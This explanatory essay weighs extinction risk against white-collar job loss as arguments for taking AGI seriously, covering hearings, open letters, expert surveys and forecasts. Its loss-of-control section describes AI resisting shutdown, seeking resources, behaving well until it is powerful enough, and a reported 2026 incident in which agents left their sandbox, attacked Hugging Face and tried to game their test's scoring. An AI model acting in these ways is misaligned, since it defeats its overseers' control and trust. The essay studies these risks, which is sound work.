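# Extinction Risk and White-Collar Job Loss as Arguments for Taking AGI Seriously

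## What the two worries are and how they came to be paired

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. People disagree about how near it is, but several leading companies are openly trying to build it. People who want society to take that effort seriously usually give one of two reasons. One is that AGI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. The other is that it could do the work of programmers, lawyers, analysts and administrators so well that employers stop paying people for it.

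Human extinction and white-collar job loss are very different fears, but since 2023 senators, campaigners and company heads have repeatedly raised them together, at least once apparently because of a misunderstanding.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) described AGI as at least as intellectually capable as a human across the board, and superintelligence as much smarter than any human across the board. Neither definition involves employment.

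An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. The second case includes a world in which everyone survives but AI systems are permanently in charge.

A knowledge worker is someone who earns a living mainly by cognitive work; in this debate "white-collar worker" means nearly the same. Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine does the tasks. An accountant who now spends the day checking accounts drafted by software has a different job but has not been displaced. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think this distinction deserves more attention. In their view, AI will change what human expertise is worth as well as eliminating jobs, so someone could keep a job but earn less for the skill behind it. The possible outcomes they describe range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence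 of human labour.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI differently. Its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered when it was new, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns work at least as much as intelligence, because a machine that met it would do most paid work better than the people now doing it. A machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not do most people's jobs would not qualify.

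Anyone who accepts this definition and believes OpenAI will succeed has therefore granted that mass displacement is technically possible. It might still not happen, because a system that outperforms a worker can also cost more. Customers may want to deal with a person, the law may require one, and new kinds of work may appear.

OpenAI has not always used this wording. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that by April 2026 chief executive Sam Altman had rewritten the company's principles to focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

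### Soon, large, urgent

The phrase "taking AGI seriously" combines three claims: that AGI may come soon, that its effects would be very large, and that it deserves priority now. A person can hold any of these without the others. For example, someone could expect enormous effects, but only in fifty years, or expect AGI within five years but think that governments have more pressing things to do.

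How bad an outcome would be is not evidence of how soon it will happen. Suppose someone shows convincingly that AGI, whenever it came, would probably kill everyone. The argument is equally strong whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2090, so it gives no reason to expect the earlier date. It does give a reason to act on a smaller probability than we otherwise would, but that bears on how to prioritize AGI rather than when to expect it.

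Job displacement is another matter, because people can observe it. If firms start replacing analysts with software, and the software keeps the work, the analysts have suffered a harm and everyone else has learned something about the software. A toy calculation shows how this works. The numbers are invented. Say there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. Say that widespread displacement of knowledge workers over the next few years has a 60% chance of happening if AGI is near, and a 20% chance if it is not (ordinary automation might manage it). Then, if the displacement happens:

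P(near | displacement) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

The probability that AGI is near has roughly doubled. If the displacement doesn't happen, the same arithmetic gives (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11, so the absence of job losses is evidence that AGI is not near. The argument that AGI would be lethal whenever it came is equally likely to be sound whether or not AGI is near, so it doesn't change the original 20%.

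People disagree about how far apart the 60% and the 20% really are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the labour market is informative about AI's capabilities. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that large companies had not rebuilt their workflows around language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, not because management was stodgy. Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called the appeal to slow adoption "cope for missing capabilities". Others reply that businesses take years to adopt even tools that work, in which case a quiet labour market is weak evidence about what the tools can do. Job cuts can also be misleading evidence, since a firm may cut staff because it expects AI to do the work, or for unrelated reasons, and credit the technology.

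Patel was describing the models of 2025, so his argument may not apply to later ones. He also treats the three claims separately. He took the lack of labour effects as a sign that AGI had not arrived, but he still expected it within a decade or two and thought that most people were underestimating how much it would change.

A risk can deserve priority without a confident forecast that it will happen. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that Europe should prepare for widespread job displacement because the scenario is plausible enough and the disruption would be severe, though it does not predict that displacement will occur. It compares this to preparing for pandemics or interruptions to the energy supply, which Europe does without knowing whether they will come. People worried about extinction reason in much the same way, and also often compare AI with pandemics.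 Both groups have to decide how likely a scenario must be to justify preparing for it, and that threshold could reasonably be much lower for extinction than for unemployment.

### From a blog post to a Senate hearing

In 2015 Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought the most probable scenario was that a system pursuing some other goal would have a use for resources that humans need and would wipe people out in the process, without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. The post does not mention employment.

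Altman found it difficult to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that the technology would be very dangerous and then assume that it was never coming or definitely far off. His case for priority therefore rested on both the size of the danger and the uncertainty about when it would arrive.

Eight years later, both worries appeared in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They asked whether to let machines spread propaganda through the channels people rely on for information, whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling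 ones", whether to build nonhuman minds that could end up replacing people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. In this report, loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them.

The two worries also appear together in the letter's references, where a study of language models' potential effect on the labour market is listed among works on power-seeking AI and superintelligence. The signatories gave both worries as reasons for the same pause, but offered no argument connecting job loss to loss of control. They did write that AI systems were already becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and their phrase about fulfilling jobs suggests that they were concerned about more than lost wages.

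The exchange that people remember took place on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing an AI clone of his voice reading a text by ChatGPT. Then, speaking for himself, he said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was a "looming new industrial revolution" and "the displacement of millions of workers". When questioning Altman, he read out the 2015 sentence about the existence of humanity. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he continued, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare in the long term. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared this concern.

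Altman did not correct him. He said he expected a significant impact on jobs but that its shape was very difficult to predict. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than jobs. He said it would automate some jobs away entirely, and he believed the new ones would be much better. He did not mention a threat to humanity's existence. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also talked about jobs in her answer.

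Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, expected AGI to replace a large fraction of human jobs eventually, perhaps in fifty years, but said that it was not close. He also said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. According to the rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Altman again began with jobs, then said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry "cause significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not use the word extinction, even when prompted directly.

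The blogger jesswhittles later recalled, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, that people mocked Blumenthal's remark all over Twitter, and she thinks the mockery quite reasonable. Her version moves the hearing to July 2023, drops a word from Altman's sentence and leaves out Blumenthal's comment about his own nightmare. The subcommittee did meet again on 25 July, but Hendrix's *Transcript* of that hearing (2023) shows that the witnesses were Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. The missing words matter a little. Blumenthal said "may" and went straight on to his own fear, so he could have been steering the conversation towards the subject he cared about rather than misreading the quotation, though the record does not settle which. She also suggests that the senator was less wrong than he sounded, since people who no longer do any of the work might lose their say over the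 resources they live on, an idea now known as gradual disempowerment.

### One sentence in 2023, a longer list in 2025

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, which did not mention jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May that he and hundreds of others had agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in computer science. The centre deliberately kept the statement short. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, it explains that experts and the public were already discussing a broad range of AI risks, but that people could still find it difficult to voice concern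 about the most severe ones.

The signatories said outright that the risk should be a priority, and they assumed that the effects could be very large. They gave no date for AGI. Readers may reasonably have inferred that it was fairly near, since the heads of the leading labs were unlikely to warn of something they thought was a century away, but signing the statement didn't commit anyone to that view. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said only that it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place.

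By 2025 writers were deliberately joining the two worries. *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (Drago, 2025), an essay in *Time* written with Rudolf Laine, ran under a summary warning readers that they could lose their jobs to AGI and that what followed would shape the course of human history.

In October of that year the Future of Life Institute published a new open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble lists concerns, starting with "human economic obsolescence" and disempowerment, followed by losses of freedom, dignity and control, then national security, and finally potential human extinction. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*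 (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now carries under a later date, uses the same order, "beginning with economic displacement". Hardin also makes a claim about timing that the 2023 sentence lacked, writing that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away.

The coalition was unusually mixed. Bengio and Hinton signed again, this time with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, while the Future of Life Institute's page of open letters gives 134,015, with no explanation of the difference. Neither number can be read as a count of people worried about their jobs, because the concerns are all in the preamble and the sentence that people signed mentions neither work nor extinction. People who care only about employment or only about survival could sign it, which may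 well be why such a varied group did.

### Frontier systems in late 2026

How close frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) has come to AGI depends on the definition. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made up of work projects, bears fairly directly on OpenAI's definition. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, reported that in autumn 2025 the best AI agent could automate 2.5% of those projects, even though AI systems already scored highly on narrower tests. By that measure, they were nowhere near doing most economically valuable work. But the newsletter also reported steady improvement, and frontier systems have advanced a good deal in the year since, so the 2.5% figure is a 2025 baseline and a poor guide to what current systems can do. OpenAI has much higher expectations. In *Built for broad benefit*, it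 predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years, while people continue to set the direction and exercise judgment. This is a forecast from an interested party, and the document offers no measurement to support it. If it proves right, AI researchers will be among the first knowledge workers to hand over a large part of their work to AI, and that work is building more capable AI.

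## The argument from extinction and loss of control

The extinction argument starts from a premise similar to OpenAI's prediction that AI will soon set the pace of AI research. If AI helps people build better AI, progress may continue past the human level, and people would then share the world with systems far more capable than they are.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two routes to extinction that writers on the subject usually describe. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example by creating a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. This could happen without AGI. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people cannot stop them. The second route usually presupposes AGI or superintelligence, and it is the more prominent concern in the literature.

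### Four premises

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, gives a short version of the loss-of-control argument. Katja Grace leads a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers, and, as her title suggests, she thinks the two worries often coincide. She lists three premises and relies on a fourth:

1. AI will outperform humans at everything.
2. People will build it as agents that pursue goals.
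3. Those goals will not be the right ones.
4. Where goals conflict, those of the more capable agents will prevail.

If all four are true, humanity loses control over its future, but the argument for extinction requires a further step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction strictly, as the point when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. A disaster that killed billions could still fall short of that, because people live all over the planet, some depend much less on infrastructure than others, and some might adapt even after modern institutions had collapsed. The usual argument for why loss of control would lead to extinction is Altman's 2015 point about resources. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, describes a version in which AI systems need more energy and cover the farmland with solar panels, and everyone starves.

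### Better than people at everything

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an "intelligence explosion", with each improvement making the next one easier. Researchers have since built systems that improve themselves to a limited extent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. The idea has also become respectable. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and others.

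But a program that improves itself a little may soon run out of improvements, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* itself cautions that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Many researchers also doubt that present methods can reach AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 27% agreed that present methods could do so, using a demanding definition of AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers, and 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech.ro's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

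Someone who holds the premise can accept most of this, because the premise doesn't specify a date or a method. An AI that slowly overtook people by 2070, using techniques nobody has thought of yet, would satisfy it. AGI could also arrive soon even if it needs a breakthrough. About two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI already existed or would within five years, so some of those who think a breakthrough is needed must expect it soon.

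The argument also doesn't need AI to surpass people at "everything". An AI that far surpassed people at strategy, persuasion and computer security would be dangerous enough, even if it couldn't repair a boiler. This premise is probably the hardest of the four to reject if no date is given, but it becomes much more doubtful with an early date, and the argument's urgency depends on the date.

### Agents that pursue goals

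In this debate, an agent is a system that takes actions to bring about some outcome, often over many steps and with little supervision. Words like "goal" and "want" can be misleading. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks moves that lead to winning, and the argument only requires agents to want things in this sense.

The main reason to expect agents is that they are useful. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), this year people began giving agents jobs such as researching markets, approaching suppliers and negotiating contracts. An assistant that must ask permission before every step saves its owner less time than one that doesn't, so companies have a standing incentive to give agents more independence. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the newspaper that as AI automates more of society "we are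 handing over more and more power to it".

The argument applies to AI tools if people use them as agents, and a careful company that sells only tools cannot prevent a less careful one from selling agents. Many experts still think of AI as a tool. Altman called GPT-4 a tool in his Senate testimony, and 37% of the people Field surveyed agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

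The tool view still has some merit. A system that carries out the task its user has just set and then stops has no aims beyond that task, so it would have far less reason to resist correction than a system with lasting aims. Developers have already built agents that stop when the task is done, so a modest reading of the premise is true. It is much less clear whether they will build agents with lasting aims, deliberately or by accident, and the rest of the argument is strongest if they do.

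### The wrong goals

Alignment is the task of giving an AI goals that match what people intend. Swoboda and colleagues report two reasons to expect this to be difficult. The first is that people find it hard to specify what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. The second, called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, acquire resources, improve its abilities and protect the goal from alteration, because each of these helps it achieve the goal. If this thesis is right, even a mundane goal can bring an AI into conflict with people. For example, a system whose only aim was to calculate digits of a number would have a reason to acquire more electricity, because it could then calculate more digits.

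Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, finds this implausible. She told *El País* in 2024, speaking of a hypothetical superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". A system does not seem superintelligent if it cannot work out that people want to stay alive.

The standard reply is that a machine could understand human values without sharing them, as a good fraudster understands his victim's wishes. On this view, a machine that understood people so well would not make Midas's mistake out of ignorance. It would know what its makers meant, and the open question is whether their training had given it any motive to act accordingly. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, wrote that no reliable method existed for keeping an AGI's goals in line with human ones.

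However, the reply to Mitchell shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Developers might still succeed in instilling them, as Grace allows. Anyone defending the third premise as she states it therefore needs evidence about how well alignment methods work on the systems people actually build, and how well they will keep working as those systems improve.

### The more capable side prevails

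Swoboda and colleagues outline a scenario in which people build a highly capable AI agent with the wrong goals. Its owners notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals. The AI resists because it can achieve very little once it is shut down. If it is superintelligent, it can anticipate what they will try, exploit weaknesses in the systems they depend on, and persuade some of them to change their minds. Grace puts less weight on a confrontation. She calls the deliberate killing of everyone "a pretty wild corner case" and thinks AI systems could win by familiar means, such as earning, investing and persuading better than people can.

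The simplest objection is that someone would switch the AI off. Of Field's respondents, 35% agreed that we can always do this if AIs behave badly. A more careful version is that AI is unlikely to go from harmless to unstoppable overnight, so people will have many chances to notice trouble and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues count this "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument among the three most popular objections to worrying about extinction.

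Proponents can answer that an intelligence explosion would leave few chances to catch problems. For slower progress, they commonly give one of two other answers. One is that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave without being stopped. The other is that people might see the warning signs and carry on, because a rival company would overtake them or because too much of the economy had come to depend on the system. There are many precedents for institutions carrying on in this way, but they also sometimes stop. Overall, this premise looks strong for a superintelligence and much weaker for an AGI that roughly matches people, because there are billions of people and they already control infrastructure such as power stations.

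People can be unsure of the premises and still worry about the conclusion. If each of the four premises has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of losing control is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If loss of control then has a 50% chance of leading to extinction, the chance of extinction is about 3%. With 80% for each of the five steps, it is 33%. These inputs are invented, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. The method is also biased, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely.

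### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, adds that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents of their own.

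These incidents support the second premise most directly. The agents pursued an outcome over many steps, coordinated with one another and did things nobody had authorised, which fits poorly with the view of AI as a tool.

They lend the third premise some support. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, but the agents did so while pursuing something close to what it had asked for, which is roughly Midas's predicament. However, the test was a test of hacking, so the agents were already trying to break into systems, and an interest in how a test is scored is very different from a lasting ambition to gather power.

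The attack does not bear on the first premise, because skill at hacking is little evidence of being better than people at everything. It also has little bearing on the fourth, because the agents did not defeat a determined effort to stop them and investigators could reconstruct what they had done. However, the people running the test missed the attack while it was happening, which counts somewhat against the checkpoints objection.

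### What AI researchers say

The best-known estimates of the danger come from AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys, which since 2016 has polled people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six venues the year before. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old.

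Respondents gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, to an outcome that the previous round described as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in that round, from 1,321 answers.

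The median doubled in a year while the mean hardly changed. People tend to choose round numbers when asked for a probability like this, so the typical researcher may have moved up only to the next round number. The samples also differ, and with a 10% response rate, people with strong views in either direction may have been more likely to reply.

The wording of the question also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round for how it framed the extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, and accepts that the group's terse description of its 2022 survey may have been partly to blame. Framing does affect the surveys' forecasts of timing. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.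 When AI Impacts asked the seemingly similar question of when every occupation would be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Since a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, the difference between 5% and 10% on the far stranger question of extinction deserves little weight.

The answers depend as much on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered an adapted version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, and partly attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% to the kind of person who attends such an event.

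Other panels have answered narrower questions. Mandel describes a forecasting tournament, published in 2023, that included 32 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 about much smaller disasters.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median | Source |
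|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Mandel |
| Superforecasters, tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Mandel |
| Experts, 2026 panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 70% | Forecasting Research Institute |

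These estimates cover different outcomes, so quoting any one of them as "the risk from AI" would be misleading. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about a serious accident and much less worried about extinction, though the two questions went to different panels, years apart. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe did not have to mean extinction. The examples given were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, which would be terrible but would leave nearly everyone alive.

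Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree so much. About a tenth of those invited responded, rating their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought that catastrophic risks were overstated and tended to want AGI sooner. People in the other saw AI as an agent that might escape control. More than three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

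The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field infers that better explanations would help, and they might. But unfamiliarity could as easily be a result of scepticism as a cause, since people who find a subject far-fetched don't usually read up on it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship to which Field also belonged.

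Surveys like these are good evidence about opinion. They show that a large share of AI researchers do not regard the danger as negligible, so a critic can't dismiss it as the preoccupation of a few eccentrics. They also show how little the field agrees. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

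Researchers' estimates are poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases, and Mandel notes that forecasters have only loose analogies to start from, not a closely matching class of events. Knowing how to train a neural network may not help much with predicting what societies will do with one. Researchers can also believe a danger is real without considering it the most important one. In the 2024 round, 83% of researchers had serious concerns about AI spreading false information, while 46% had serious concerns about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of over 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

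### The warnings of September 2026

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. Several of these researchers stated their views publicly in September 2026.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and gave his reasons on X. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

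Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him. He wrote that he and others really did believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (post reproduced in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). He also called the risk from present models low, so his estimate was about future systems.

Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his figure as a 10% chance by 2030. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas 10% between now and 2100 would be about 0.14% a year. Hubinger was therefore making a claim about timing as well as severity, unlike the AI Impacts respondents, who were given no date.

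Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading labs. In them, according to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Irving gave no timeframe in the statement cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The highest figure there is from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a 70% chance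 within three years if governments don't regulate and developers don't agree to slow down.

Insiders see unreleased systems and know about failures before anyone else does. Coxon and Turner also gave up their jobs, which makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as advertising. But the people who spoke up were not a random sample. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented among them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Shendruk fairly complains that a number like 10% sounds scientific when no data lie behind it. People inside a lab may learn that systems are improving quickly and that their makers don't fully control them, so their warnings are better evidence for the premises about capability and alignment than for any particular percentage.

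### Why a modest probability is enough

People who hold the argument rarely claim that extinction is likely. They claim that it is likely enough. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) is:

- at 1%, 80 million
- at 5%, 400 million
- at 10%, 800 million

Even without counting people not yet born, the lowest of these is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Some people reach the same view without this calculation. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said that "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI hacker was too great. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and extinction is far worse than the catastrophes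 those frameworks usually cover.

The most quoted estimate, AI Impacts' 10%, covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so multiplying it by the world's population gives too high a figure for expected deaths (800 million). The tournament's estimates cover extinction alone. The AI experts' 3% implies 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 30 million. This eightfold disagreement matters, but even the lower figure would put AI among the worst dangers people face.

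The sum also measures only the danger, whereas a government has to choose between responses. To do that, it needs to know how much each response would lower the probability of extinction and what would be lost by adopting it. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a year's delay in developing AGI would lead to a million deaths because medical advances came later. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a small reduction, but a badly designed pause could fail to achieve it, or even raise the risk by letting less careful developers take the lead. Mandel warns that too much precaution can block a technology that people later need in order to survive.

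Another worry is that the probability of extinction is little better than a guess. Suppose someone can't decide between 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and gives each equal weight. The average is 3.7%, or nearly 300 million expected deaths, and the 10% estimate accounts for nine-tenths of it. If they instead give the 10% estimate only 3% of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two, the total falls to about 67 million. The result depends mostly on how much weight one gives the highest credible estimate, which is the judgement that the evidence does least to settle.

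Mandel thinks we may be able to calculate expected values of this kind with little or no confidence. Someone who agrees should stop quoting the 800 million figure, but should not treat the risk as zero either, since a guess of zero has no more data behind it than a guess of 10%. A weaker argument doesn't need the arithmetic. It holds that the premises are plausible, nobody has refuted them, and the outcome would be irreversible. That seems enough to justify research, monitoring and preparation. It is less useful for deciding whether to make a very large sacrifice, such as halting AI development altogether, because that decision depends on how large the risk is.

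Critics sometimes go further and unfairly compare the argument to Pascal's mugging, a philosophers' puzzle in which a stranger promises so vast a reward that even an absurdly small chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. A 1% or 5% risk is not absurdly small, and people insure their houses against fires much less likely than that. The calculation above also counts only people now alive, so a tiny chance of extinction would not justify reorganising an industry. At one chance in a billion, 8 billion lives come to eight expected deaths.

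The charge does apply once the calculation includes future generations. If the future holds 10 quadrillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. The conclusion then hardly depends on evidence about AI, and a sceptic who has given reasons for a minute probability can fairly object that no reasons would have been enough. The charge can also apply to small contributions, because even if the risk of extinction is 5%, the chance that one person's petition or donation makes the difference may be tiny.

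## The argument from the displacement of knowledge workers

Many people who worry about mass unemployment think AI is quite likely to put large numbers of knowledge workers out of a job within a few years, so they don't need to appeal to small probabilities. They describe a familiar process in which employers find a cheaper way to get the work done.

### What Amodei forecast and how he revised it

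In May 2025 Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he could imagine a future with a cure for cancer, economic growth of 10% a year and a fifth of people out of work. Its reporters expected companies to stop creating new posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally swap existing staff for AI agents. The first losses would then be hard to spot, because they wouldn't involve layoffs.

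For unemployment to reach 20%, the upper end of Amodei's range, many experienced workers would have to lose their jobs along with half of entry-level white-collar workers, or the damage would have to spread to the rest of the economy. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the US unemployment rate for June 2026 as 4.2%, so reaching even 10% would take a rise of about six points. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, such jobs would have to make up about 12% of all jobs to produce that rise. To produce 20% unemployment, they would have to make up nearly a third, which is surely too many.

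Amodei was unusually specific, but others in the industry have made similar predictions. Altman said in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". The economist Luis Garicano quotes this remark in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, though he sees no sign of an apocalypse yet. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans* (Nolan, 2025) reports that two Anthropic researchers predicted in June 2025 that widespread automation of white-collar work could come within a few years.

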